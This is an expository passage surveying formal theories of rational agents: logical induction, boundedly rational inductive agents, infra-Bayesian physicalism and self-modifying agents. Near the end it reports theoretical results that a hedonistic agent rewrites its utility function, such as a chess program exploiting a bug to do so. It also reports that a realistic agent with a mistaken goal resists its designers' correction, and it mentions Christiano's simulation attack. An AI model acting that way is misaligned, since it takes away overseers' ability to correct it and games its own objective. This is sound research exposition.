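The proofs work by showing that if a logical inductor lacked some good property, an efficient trader could exploit the lack. For example, if the price of a sentence kept moving back and forth between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy at 0.4 and sell at 0.6 forever. So every price converges, and the limiting prices form a consistent probability distribution over the worlds that the axioms allow.

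Convergence alone is a weak guarantee, since a reasoner could price every sentence at zero until its proof appeared. A logical inductor also learns to price theorems accurately before their proofs appear. If an efficient program can write out a sequence of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* tends to 1, however long the proofs take. In the example above, for large *n*, a logical inductor would price φₙ near 1 by day *n* even if the proof took 2ⁿ days. It also learns relations between sentences before they can be proved. If exactly three of every seven sentences in some list are true, the seven prices eventually sum to about 3, though the reasoner may be unable to tell which three are true.

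If no efficient method can predict a distant digit of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 0.10 until the reasoner learns the digit. More generally, logical inductors are calibrated, as Kusum's reflective predictor is, if the percentage of truths among the sentences at a given price converges. For example, it doesn't converge if sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each block are all true or all false, depending on a single unpredictable digit. A price of 0.50 is right for every sentence, but the running percentage of truths swings up and down forever.

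Logical inductors also learn to price sentences about their own prices accurately. If the price of φₙ on day *n* is clearly between 0.6 and 0.7, the price that day of the sentence stating this tends to 1 as *n* grows. If a sentence states that its own price on day *n* will be below 0.80, its price on day *n* tends to 0.80. The price gets so close to 0.80 that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on, and it appears 80 per cent likely to be below.

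As for the future, today's price of a sentence comes to equal the price that the inductor expects it to have later. A stronger result is, roughly,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\bigl(\varphi\mid \mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\varphi)>p\bigr)\gtrsim p$$

Conditional on later giving φ a probability above 0.95, the inductor gives φ a probability of at least 0.95, even if φ looks unlikely today. This is a possible basis for trusting a successor. The precise theorem uses a blurred threshold because the version with a sharp threshold is false. One counterexample is a sentence stating that the inductor will later give that same sentence a probability below one half. Conditional on the later probability being one half or more, the sentence is certainly false, so the inductor gives it a probability near 0.

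The inductor's trust in its axioms is similarly limited. If it reasons from the standard axioms of arithmetic, it comes to expect that no proof of a contradiction exists within any length that a program can calculate. But it never becomes certain that no such proof exists at any length, because the axioms neither prove nor disprove this.

### Solomonoff's mixture as a special case

Some of the sentences can stand for facts outside mathematics, such as the bits of a camera feed, on which the axioms have no bearing. The inductor then learns from both observation and proof. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting prices for sequences of such bits dominate Solomonoff's universal mixture.

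The mixture does not dominate the limiting prices. The limiting prices give a positive probability to the whole infinite set of axioms of arithmetic, or of set theory if it is consistent. If a universal mixture did the same, a program could use it to produce, with positive probability, a complete and consistent extension of arithmetic, which is impossible. This result does not apply to the limiting prices because they are limit computable but not lower semicomputable.

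Leike and Hutter required any ideal to be limit computable, and logical induction is. But the comparison with Solomonoff concerns only the limit. At any finite step, the algorithm has assigned probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and the theorem guarantees nothing about how good those probabilities are.

### The cost

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "abysmal" but don't state it, because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and candidate prices. Capping a trader's losses, as they describe it, means checking every plausible way of marking the sentences it trades on true or false, which is over a billion cases for thirty unsettled and unrelated sentences. The algorithm searches for prices by blind trial and error. Useful traders may also come late in the list, and the thousandth starts with a weight below 10⁻³⁰¹.

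No program of this kind can have a computable bound on how quickly its prices converge. Suppose one could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price must be within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. One could then test any sentence by searching for a proof while checking its price against these deadlines. If the sentence is a theorem, the search would eventually find a proof. If it is not, its limiting price is below 1, so the price would eventually miss a deadline. This procedure would decide which sentences are theorems, which no program can do.

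The algorithm also uses more computing time each day, without limit. It therefore models a reasoner that has never finished thinking, but not one confined to a fixed machine.

### Actions one will not take

Logical induction is a theory of belief, and its criterion does not specify how an agent should choose actions. The algorithm also has no way to direct its effort towards the question an agent needs answered. The natural rule for choosing, which is to estimate the reward given each action and take the action with the highest estimate, fails for the reason shown by the puzzle of the five- and ten-dollar bills.

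The proof-based agent that Demski and Garrabrant describe looks for a proof that taking the five leads to some amount and taking the ten leads to a smaller one. If it finds such a proof it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let *P* be the statement "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0". If *P* had a proof, the agent would find it and take the five. *P* would then be true. Its first half would hold because the five pays $5, and its second half would hold because the agent does not take the ten and a false condition implies anything. The agent can prove all of this, so it can prove that if *P* is provable, *P* is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So, given enough time to search, the agent proves *P* and takes the five, even though the ten is worth more.

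An agent that uses a logical inductor can also wrongly take $5 over $10, but because of missing evidence rather than a false proof. Suppose the agent habitually takes the five. The price of "I take the ten today" is 0.001, and the price of "I take the ten and get $10" is 0.0001. The agent estimates its chance of getting $10 if it takes the ten by dividing the second price by the first, which gives 10 per cent. The ten therefore looks worth $1, so the agent takes the five again. A trader who knows that taking the ten yields $10 can buy shares in "I take the ten and get $10", but they become worthless each time the agent takes the five. The logical induction criterion doesn't penalize the bad estimate, because it penalizes only estimates that traders can profit from betting against.

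The same gap affects any question about what would follow from something false. In 1993, a mathematician could sensibly say what would be true if Fermat's last theorem were false, but now that Andrew Wiles has proved the theorem, strict logic allows any answer. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a logical inductor to give reasonable answers while the proof is still missing, but they have not proved that it will.

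The usual remedy is exploration. If the agent takes each bill at random on at least one day in a hundred, and no trader can predict which days, bets about the ten keep paying out and the estimate has to improve. But the agent must make bad choices to learn, and some may be fatal, as with the exploring agents of Kim and Lee. It also learns what happens when it takes an action at random, which may differ from what would happen if it took the action on purpose, if other agents can tell the difference.

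### Testing advice instead of pricing sentences

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) addresses action more directly. In each round *t*, an agent faces a finite set of options, picks one and receives a reward *r*ₜ between 0 and 1. The theory does not define what reward the other options would have given. The agent also announces an estimate *e*ₜ of its reward. A *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an option each round and promises a reward for it. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions.

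It must not overestimate on average in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\le T}(e_t-r_t)\le 0$$

The agent must also have good reason to reject any hypothesis that keeps promising more reward than the agent itself estimates. It has to follow such a hypothesis in infinitely many test rounds and keep a record of the total reward received minus the total promised. This record must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

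In the puzzle of the two bills, with rewards scaled to 0.5 and 1, one simple hypothesis always recommends taking the ten and promises a reward of 1. The agent gets that reward every time it tests the hypothesis, so it can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent's estimate must be 1, and to avoid overestimating, it must take the ten in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. The agent never has to work out what an untaken action would have paid.

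Oesterheld and colleagues also consider an *adversarial offer*. The safe option pays ½ for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program picks the safe option in this problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent cannot both be omniscient and pick the better option, because whichever it picks, the other pays more. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the safe option, because the hypothesis that it pays ½ is always right.

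A standard alternative is to require low *regret*, the gap between the agent's average reward and what the best fixed option would have earned. In the adversarial offer, an agent that always plays safe earns ½ per round and has a regret of ½. One that alternates has a lower regret, ¼, but also earns less, ¼ per round. An agent can achieve low regret by making random choices that the environment cannot predict, but Oesterheld and colleagues think it implausible that rationality should require such choices, partly because minimizing regret can mean earning less.

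They build such an agent with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The winner pays its bid, decides the agent's choice and collects the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of wealth. The auction also pays small allowances so that they can bid again, for example 1/(*n i*²) to hypothesis *i* in round *n*. Each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, but the average paid out per round tends to zero. The agent's total overestimate can't exceed the allowances paid so far, which in this example come to about 24 at most after a million rounds.

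The theory covers less than AIXI's. It evaluates an option only by the current round's reward, so it does not address plans such as jumping into the water to swim to a better island. It also assumes that another round always follows, which leaves out fatal mistakes. It predicts little about games, because two such agents can settle into almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee alone. They may learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played for immediate rewards, but the theory does not favor that outcome over the others. It is an open question whether one criterion could provide both this kind of choice and the consistent beliefs of a logical inductor.

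### Beating fast methods by being slow

Wyeth doubts that this general approach can lead to a theory of bounded agents. He criticizes work on *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning anything. He observes that the best current proposals outperform every heuristic that runs in polynomial time but take exponential time themselves. He does not name logical induction, but the objection plainly applies to the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, which beats efficient traders by using more computation than they do.

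It applies much less to the auction. If every hypothesis runs in time proportional to *g*(*t*), Oesterheld and colleagues can compute their agent in time proportional to *g*(*t*)*q*(*t*), where *q* can grow arbitrarily slowly as long as it grows without limit. If *q* is the base-2 logarithm, the extra factor in round one million is about 20, ignoring constants. They also prove that, except in trivial cases, no such agent can run within the time limit of the hypotheses it covers.

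These bounds cover the time per round, not the number of rounds the agent needs. With the allowances above, the thousandth hypothesis receives a millionth of the first one's allowance, so the agent may take a very long time to act on good advice that far down the list. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this delay as a consequence of using a general method. Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal program needs no such period of learning, but finding it is hard in general.

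## The view that beliefs are about which computations the world runs: infra-Bayesian physicalism

When the world is too large to model, the agent that Oesterheld and colleagues built tests advice instead. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, keep the world model but allow it to be incomplete. They call their general theory of such beliefs *infra-Bayesianism*. In 2021 they used it to build *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory of agents whose beliefs and values are about which computations the world runs.

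### Hypotheses that describe part of a world

Bayesian learning can go badly wrong when none of the agent's hypotheses is true, and an agent smaller than its world should expect this. Kosoy, in an interview with Filan (2021), blamed Bayesian agents' unavoidable assumption that the world is no harder to compute than their hypotheses. An agent is certain of this from the start because it can only use distributions that it has the resources to compute. The assumption is false in a world that contains a simulation of the agent.

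In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a *credal set*, a closed set of probability distributions that includes every mixture of its members. One hypothesis about an endless string of bits might be that all the even-numbered bits are 0. Its credal set contains every distribution that makes this certain, whatever the distribution implies about the odd-numbered bits. The agent judges a policy by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set, as if an adversary had picked it. If the agent has several credal sets *C*_i with weights ζ_i, it chooses

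$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\sum_i\zeta_i\,\min_{\mu\in C_i}\mathbb{E}_\mu^\pi[\text{total reward}]$$

Suppose an agent bets on one of two lamps each day, earns 1 if that lamp lights, and then sees what both lamps did. The first lamp lights at random on 60 per cent of days. A Bayesian agent assumes that the second lamp has some fixed chance of lighting, and estimates it from the lamp's record. An infra-Bayesian agent has a single credal set, which fixes the first lamp's chance at 0.6 and leaves the second lamp's behaviour completely open. Betting on the first lamp is worth 0.6 in the worst case and betting on the second is worth 0, so it always bets on the first. Their long-run average rewards are as follows:

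| Second lamp | Bayesian agent | Infra-Bayesian agent |
|---|---|---|
| always lights | 1 | 0.6 |
| lights at random on half of days | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| lights only when the agent bets on the first lamp | 0.36 | 0.6 |

In the last row, something in the world predicts the agent. The second lamp's record improves when the Bayesian bets on the first lamp and worsens when it bets on the second, so the record stays near 60 per cent, where the two bets look equally good. The Bayesian therefore bets on the first lamp on about 60 per cent of days and wins 60 per cent of those bets, for an average of 0.36. The infra-Bayesian avoids this problem without knowing anything about the second lamp, whereas the Bayesian would need to start with a hypothesis in which that lamp depends on its bet.

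The first row shows how much the agent loses by being this cautious. Adding a second hypothesis can reduce that loss. Suppose the infra-Bayesian agent gives weight 0.1 to the hypothesis that the second lamp always lights, and 0.9 to its original credal set. It can then bet on the second lamp until that lamp fails to light, and on the first lamp after that. Over 100 days, this plan gains 40 if the new hypothesis is true and loses at most 0.6 otherwise. The weighted gain is 4 and the weighted loss is at most 0.54, so the agent adopts the plan.

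Averaging over the credal set would not give the same protection, because the average is a single distribution with a definite forecast for the second lamp. Kusum's reflective predictor can also learn from some incomplete models, but it needs an oracle.

### Keeping to a plan

Judging by the worst case makes learning from evidence harder. Suppose a siren may sound in the morning. If it doesn't, the agent earns 1. If it does, the agent chooses between a safe reward of 0.5 and a gamble. The credal set consists of two distributions and their mixtures:

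| | Chance of the siren | Gamble pays | Total if it plans to gamble | Total if it plans to play safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Q | 0.9 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Before the morning, gambling is the better plan, with a worst case of 0.90 against 0.55 for the safe option. If the agent hears the siren, updates P and Q separately and takes the worst case again, the gamble is worth 0 and the safe option 0.5, so it abandons the plan to gamble.

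Kosoy and Appel prevent this by keeping, for each distribution, the probability it assigned to what happened and an *offset*, which is its expected reward from the cases that didn't happen. For P these are 0.1 and 0.9, and for Q they are 0.9 and 0.1. The agent multiplies the probability by the reward still to come and adds the offset. This gives the same totals as before, so the agent still gambles. Kosoy acknowledges that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already found an equivalent rule. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) identifies the offset as what distinguishes infra-Bayesian beliefs from ordinary credal sets.

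### The trouble with describing a world through percepts

An infra-Bayesian agent can still be dualistic. Its hypotheses can be incomplete, but like AIXI's, they are about its own actions and percepts. Physical theories are about particles or fields, so to predict what a camera will record, the agent also needs a *bridge rule* that translates the physical state into pixels. In a second interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy argues that such rules can be far more complicated than the physics.

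They also distort what counts as simple. Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera and every pixel goes black. One hypothesis is that physics works as usual. Another is that it does so except that a constant of nature changes once all the pixels are black. If the exception takes 20 extra bits to describe in terms of pixels, a dualistic agent gives the second hypothesis about a millionth of the weight of the first. Describing the same exception in terms of particles would require picking out this camera from everything else in the universe. If that took 1,000 bits, the relative weight would be about 10⁻³⁰¹.

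A defender of universal mixtures can answer that a thousand-bit bridge rule adds at most about a thousand bits to the mixture's total prediction loss. Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent can lose much more when it has to act. If it earns a reward only by entering a 20-bit password, the password adds 20 bits to the description of the world but may take a million attempts to find. Rare mistakes can also be the ones that matter most. The bound on prediction loss still holds, but it is a poor guide to how much an agent may lose.

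### Beliefs about mathematics and physics together

Infra-Bayesian physicalism replaces percepts with facts about computations and facts about physics. A *computational universe* assigns an output to every program on some list. For example, a program that computes 7 × 9 outputs 63 in one computational universe and 42 in another. Γ is the set of all computational universes, most of which are wrong. Even a program that never halts is assigned an output, which is harmless because nothing that happens could contradict it. Φ is the set of possible physical states, where each state is an entire history of the universe. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one hypothesis can be about particles and another about fields.

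A hypothesis Θ is a set of distributions over pairs (*y*, *x*), where *y* is a computational universe and *x* is a physical state. Each distribution's probabilities may sum to less than 1, which serves the same purpose as the offset. Suppose a computer is about to display the result of a long calculation. The agent may have no idea what the result is or which number will appear, but still be sure that the two will match. Θ can express this link between mathematics and physics without giving either number a probability.

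From here on, the theory uses losses instead of rewards, so the worst case is the highest expected loss.

### What counts as running a program

Kosoy's informal answer is that the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different if the program's output were different. The *bridge transform* turns this into a calculation. It extends the agent's belief to triples (*y*, α, *x*), where α is a set of computational universes, the ones that the physical state leaves open. A distribution θ over triples belongs to the new belief if *y* is always a member of α and

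$$\theta_s(y',x)=\sum_{\alpha\ni y'}\;\sum_{y:\,s(y)=y'}\theta(y,\alpha,x)\quad\text{belongs to }\Theta\text{ for every }s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$$

The function *s* changes the mathematical facts. The sum keeps only the cases in which α does not rule out the changed facts, and in those cases the original belief must allow them together with the same physical state. In other words, one can change any mathematical fact that the physical world does not reflect, and the agent's belief must permit the result.

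The smallest useful case has one program *f*, which takes one input bit and returns one bit. There are four computational universes, one for each combination of *f*(0) and *f*(1), and the agent has no idea which is right. It considers two worlds, each containing only a lamp. In world A, the lamp is lit if *f*(0) = 1, and in world B, it is lit if *f*(1) = 1. If the lamp is lit, the transform allows the following:

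| World | *f*(0) | *f*(1) | What must be running |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | open | *f* on input 0 |
| B | open | 1 | *f* on input 1 |

The program *f* runs on an input if all the computational universes in α agree on its output for that input. If the lamp were wired to nothing, all four universes would remain possible, and *f* need not be running. When *f* is the agent's own program and the input is what the agent has seen, the agent can use the same test to check whether a hypothesis predicts its experience.

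A program can also run with some probability. Suppose the lamp in world A is unreliable:

| Lamp | Probability if *f*(0) = 0 | Probability if *f*(0) = 1 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| lit | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| dark | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The probability that the lamp is lit and *f*(0) is left open is at most 0.1, because the belief must permit that case whichever output is correct. The limit is 0.2 for the lamp being dark and *f*(0) being left open. The total probability that *f* does not run on input 0 is therefore at most 0.3, so it runs with probability at least 0.7. In general, this minimum is the total variation distance between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far apart they are.

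The transform needs credal sets. Suppose the agent instead gave *f*(0) = 1 a probability of exactly one half. Changing every open case to *f*(0) = 1 would raise that probability above one half, contradicting the agent's belief. So there can be no open cases, and every program the agent is unsure about in this way counts as running. For the same reason, if the agent is certain of the answer to 2 + 2, the universe always counts as running that computation.

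This raises the worry that what runs depends on what the agent believes and not on the world. Kosoy and Appel tentatively answer that an agent is part of the universe, so once it learns a mathematical fact, the universe does register that fact. They want to prove that different agents must agree about what is running, but have not done so. Until someone does, the theory's claim to describe the world from no particular point of view is incomplete.

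### Caring about computations

The agent's loss *L*(*y*, α) depends on which programs run and what they output, not on percepts or directly on the physical state. An agent that wants gliders in the Game of Life checks whether the world is running the computations that make up a history with many gliders. An agent that wants diamonds needs a theory of physics in which diamonds are defined, and checks whether the world is running a history of that theory with diamonds in it. A selfish agent cares about the inputs on which its own program runs.

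To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the part of its belief in which its own program behaves according to that policy. It then calculates

$$\mathrm{Loss}(\pi)=\sum_i\zeta_i\;\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[L(y,\alpha)\bigr]$$

where ζ_i is the weight of hypothesis Θ_i, and θ ranges over the members of its bridge transform that fit policy π. The agent picks the policy with the lowest result. It can consider actions it will never take without dividing by zero, because the credal set leaves its own output open.

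Someone has to supply the weights, as with Orseau and Ring's ρ. Kosoy wants a simplicity prior like Solomonoff's and told Filan that it would not be hard to construct, but the 2021 theory does not define one.

### What the theory makes possible

Without bridge rules, the towel is no longer a problem. A law of physics that changes when one particular camera goes dark is extremely complicated to state in terms of particles, so the agent gives it almost no weight. The agent can also use theories about its own origins, such as evolution. AIXI takes its own existence for granted, so it gains nothing from a theory that explains why it exists. A physicalist hypothesis may or may not contain the agent, and hypotheses that make the agent's existence likely have more influence on its choices.

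Physicalism also helps with a problem that the researcher Paul Christiano described. An intelligence in a simpler universe could simulate our agent and record the simulated percepts somewhere easy to describe. For a dualistic agent, the hypothesis that it is inside this simulation has a short bridge rule. If that makes the hypothesis 100 bits shorter than the true one, it starts with 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight. The simulators could imitate the agent's real percepts until a critical moment and then mislead it into doing something irreversible. A physicalist agent has no bridge rules. Kosoy and Appel think that such attacks on it remain possible but that the false hypothesis would no longer be overwhelmingly likely.

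The agent's values also apply under different physics. If an agent's loss depended on particles, it would be undefined in a universe made of fields, and translating its goals into the new physics would take another bridge rule with the same faults. Here, the bridge transform puts every hypothesis in the same terms, so one loss function applies to all of them. Kosoy and Appel also prove that the transform respects refinement. When the agent moves from a coarse description of the world to a finer one, its beliefs about which computations are running can become more precise but never contradict the old ones.

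Translating an ordinary dualistic hypothesis into physicalist terms leaves the expected loss of every policy unchanged, as long as the world does not simulate the agent in situations that never arise.

These benefits depend on accepting that only computations matter. When Filan asked, Kosoy agreed that the agent's loss would be the same in a quantum universe that contains a simulation of a classical one and in a classical universe that contains a simulation of a quantum one. An agent that wants diamonds would be equally happy with real diamonds or an exact simulation of them. Kosoy said that one can find this objectionable, or find it liberating because it removes the puzzle of what separates a simulation from the real thing. Someone who wants an actual diamond may reasonably object that the theory has changed the goal.

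### The monotonicity principle

As in the lamp example, the transform gives a minimum probability that a program runs, but never a maximum below 1. The agent can be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a finer description of the world might reveal further computations. For example, something smaller than quantum fields might encode suffering people.

The agent judges by the worst case. If it would rather a program didn't run, the worst case is always that the program runs, whatever the agent does. The resulting constraint on the agent's values, called the *monotonicity principle*, is that running more programs can never increase the loss.

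Kosoy illustrated the principle with an agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Suppose this agent likes green, hates red, and is neutral about not existing. One can write down losses that express this, but the agent will act as if each loss were the highest among all cases in which at least as much is running:

| Experiences that occur | Intended loss | Loss the agent acts on |
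|---|---|---|
| green and red | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| green only | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| red only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The agent is meant to prefer not existing to being in the red room, but it acts as if the two were equally bad. It also gains nothing from avoiding the red room once it has the green one.

For agents with wider concerns, the destruction of everything they care about is always the worst outcome, and adding a separate world can never make things worse, however much misery it contains. Many people believe instead that some fates are worse than death and that some worlds would be better not to create. A year after publishing the theory, Kosoy called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to it, and wrote that every solution she knew meant accepting something philosophically strange.

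Kosoy and Appel had suggested several responses. Humans may not be physicalist agents at all, since nothing in their evolution required it. Perhaps people who prefer death to some other fate are not certain that death is the end. Or perhaps one should simply accept the principle. The second response is ingenious, but it accounts for the preference by attributing to people a doubt that many of them deny having.

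They also argued that an AI system built on the principle might do little harm in practice. It would choose wrongly between destruction and something worse, but it would face that choice only if something had already gone badly wrong. They found a more ordinary danger in systems that serve several people. Such a system might create a separate world for each person and not treat atrocities against Bob in Alice's world as bad.

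One attractive use of the principle is in interpreting quantum mechanics. Kosoy described to Filan a preliminary account in which every measurable quantity has a value with the usual probabilities. The account leaves the correlations between these quantities completely open. For a monotone agent, the worst case is that the universe runs as few computations as it can. Kosoy believed that this reproduces the standard predictions without many branching worlds, but had worked out the details only for simple special cases. The post *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives examples.

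### Removing the principle

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, April 2025) presents a version without the constraint. Ogren credits Kosoy with the mathematics. This version starts from beliefs about pairs (*y*, α) that meet two conditions. First, the true computational universe *y* must be one of those in α. Second, if the agent considers it possible that the world leaves some outputs open, it must also consider each of those outputs possibly correct. Ogren illustrates the second condition by saying that an agent cannot know that 7 × 9 = 63 unless something in the world has computed it.

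A belief that meets both conditions is a *computationalist hypothesis*. Some of these beliefs rule out a certain program running, which the original transform could never do. To derive them from physics, Ogren defines a *conservative bridge transform*. It takes the members of the original transform in which the physical state leaves as much open as possible, then adds only what is needed to make the result a valid belief. In effect, a program runs only if the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. In the unreliable lamp example, *f* now runs on input 0 with probability 0.7, whereas the original transform allowed any probability from 0.7 to 1. The agent with the two rooms can now act on its intended losses.

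Mixing several of the new hypotheses always gives another valid hypothesis, and so does taking what they have in common. The hypotheses also capture the sensible rule that if one program runs exactly when a second program outputs 0, the second program must be running as well, because its output determines whether the first one runs.

The drawback is that learning more can now contradict what the agent believed before. Ogren gives the example of one program, whose output is 1 or 2, and a physical world with only one possible state. An agent that knows nothing about how the two are connected is certain that the program is not running. If it then learns that the output is 1, it becomes certain that the program is running. Under the original transform, the ignorant agent would have allowed that the program might or might not be running.

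Kosoy and Appel considered a similar change in 2021 but set it aside because it breaks the link between finer descriptions and more precise beliefs, which they expected to make learning harder. Kosoy still thinks the old principle was right about learning, in that an agent can learn that a program is running but can't learn with confidence that one isn't. The repair therefore lets an agent want some computation not to happen, but gives it no reliable way to find out whether the computation happened anyway.

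Kosoy has also sketched an alternative for AI systems that serve a particular person. The system's loss would depend on that person's actions and observations, which avoids monotonicity. But every hypothesis would then need a bridge rule to locate the person in the world, and the system could come to believe that it and the person are both in a simulation. Kosoy considers this acceptable because the person, reasoning the same way, would find the simulation hypothesis just as convincing.

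### What is proved about learning

The 2021 theory included many theorems about the bridge transform but none about how well a physicalist agent learns. Kosoy told Filan it should be possible to prove that if an agent can find out which universe it is in by doing an experiment, without losing anything, it will do as well as if it had known from the start. The same should hold if it can run a program to learn the output without losing anything.

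Guarantees exist for the simpler theory that infra-Bayesian physicalism builds on. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms. Each arm has a fixed credal set that the agent doesn't know, and in each round an adversary picks a distribution from the chosen arm's set. Regret is how far the agent's earnings fall short of the best worst case that any arm offers. Kosoy gives an algorithm with an upper bound on regret for certain natural classes of hypotheses, and proves lower bounds on regret for some special cases. The agent does not make long-term plans, and its hypotheses are not about computations.

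Ogren calls the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining gap in infra-Bayesian physicalism, now that monotonicity is gone. Such a theory would need a definition of regret under which a physicalist agent can keep its regret low. Kosoy has proposed a definition that does not require the agent to learn, in general, which physical universe it is in, because a single irreversible mistake can make that impossible. The agent learns about mathematics instead. It runs computations on a simulator for a long training period, writes a program based on the results, and then lets that program act in the world. The definition ignores the side effects of the training computations, because an agent that had to worry about them could not experiment freely. Kosoy has not proved that any agent meets this standard, and nobody knows how much computation the bridge transform requires.

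Kosoy has since renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism, which reflects her view that a physical theory has meaning only when combined with beliefs about computation.

The theory also has no counterpart to AIXI. Kosoy and Appel score an agent's program by how rarely a randomly drawn policy does at least as well. If one policy in 1,024 does, the score is 10 bits. The score applies only to programs, because the bridge transform has to search the world for the agent's source code, and an uncomputable agent such as AIXI has none. They expect that programs' scores have no upper limit, but they have not proved it. If they are right, there is always a better physicalist agent.

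## Where they part on self-modification

If there is always a better program, as Kosoy and Appel expect, an agent that can rewrite its own code has a reason to look for one. Suppose its present code earns 0.6 units of utility per step. A faster version would earn 0.8 if it kept the same goal, but it has a 10 per cent chance of pursuing a slightly different goal, in which case it would earn only 0.3 as measured by the present goal. On average the faster version earns 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 per step, so the agent should switch. By the same calculation, it should switch whenever the chance of a changed goal is below 40 per cent.

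This reasoning assumes that the agent judges the future by its present goal, foresees what its new code would do, and can benefit from speed. Most of the ideals drop at least one of these assumptions.

### Present goals and future goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compared three kinds of agent that can change their own code. At each step, the agent picks an ordinary action and also the policy or utility function that it will have from the next step on. The agents differ in how they value this choice:

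$$Q^{\text{ignorant}}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[u_t+\gamma V_t^{\pi}\bigr]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[u_t+\gamma V_t^{\pi'}\bigr]$$

$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[u'+\gamma V^{\pi}\bigr]$$

Here *u*_t and π are the present utility function and policy, and *u*′ and π′ are the ones the choice would install. γ is the discount factor. *V*_t scores all later steps by the present utility function, while *V* scores each step by the utility function the agent will have at that step. An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present goal but assumes its present policy will keep choosing its actions. A *realistic* agent also judges the future by its present goal, but takes the new policy into account. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the goal it will have then.

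Suppose the agent in the upgrade case has one more option, which is to install a utility function that gives every outcome a 1. It would then act at random and earn 0.2 by its present goal. Suppose also that the faster version would earn 0.8 by its own standard even if its goal had changed. The agents expect the following utility per step after the change:

| Option | Ignorant | Realistic | Hedonistic |
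|---|---|---|---|
| keep the present code | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| install the faster version | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| give every outcome a 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The last column assumes that the hedonistic agent foresees its new behaviour, which the equation above leaves out. Everitt and colleagues prove that it is always optimal for a hedonistic agent to change its utility function so that every outcome has a utility of 1, and they note that this holds with or without that foresight. In their example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to replace its own utility function, after which it has no reason to win. A realistic chess program would leave the bug alone, because its future self would play worse.

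The ignorant agent is indifferent between all three options, so it might damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues observe that agents with a dualistic view of the world are typically ignorant in this sense. AIXI is ignorant because it plans as though it will carry out all its later actions itself.

If a realistic agent's starting policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts chooses equally good actions by the original utility function, in every situation the agent actually reaches. This safety theorem shows that no optimal agent modifies itself harmfully, which strengthens Hibbard's earlier result that some optimal agent never modifies itself.

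But the theorem does not explain why an agent would want an upgrade. An optimal agent already earns the most it can, so a faster version could not raise its earnings from 0.60 to 0.75. Everitt and colleagues mention shorter computing time as a possible benefit of self-modification, but their model treats a policy only as a rule for choosing actions and ignores how long the rule takes to compute.

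Judging by the present goal also has drawbacks. If the designers wrote the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct the function. It may also remove a habit of exploring that they gave it, because exploration usually lowers expected utility.

### A world that pays for worse code

The safety theorem assumes that the world responds only to the agent's ordinary actions, never to its code. Orseau and Ring show why this assumption matters in an earlier paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011). They divide an agent into a program, which exists in the world, and an imaginary device that can run any program instantly. At each step, the program outputs an action and the next program, and it values this pair as a realistic agent would. They argue that if only the agent can read its program, it may never need to change it, because it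 can simulate any better program and take the same actions.

They then let the world read the program too, and pose what they call the *Simpleton Gambit*. A scientist whom the agent trusts offers it eternal happiness if it becomes as intelligent as a stone. An agent that maximizes reward accepts if the probability *p* that the offer is genuine is high enough:

$$p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

Here *r̄* is the average reward the agent would earn by refusing a genuine offer. If *r̄* is 0.5, a probability above two-thirds is enough. This bound is cautious because it assumes that the agent gets nothing by accepting a false offer and would have earned the maximum by refusing it.

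An agent that seeks knowledge accepts the bargain if the world will become interesting only after the agent has changed its code. An agent with a specific goal accepts if it comes to believe that it can't reach the goal any other way. Orseau and Ring could not settle whether an agent that wants to predict its observations would accept, because such an agent eventually predicts well without any bargain. An agent whose only goal is to keep its original code always refuses. Orseau and Ring present these results as arguments rather than full proofs.

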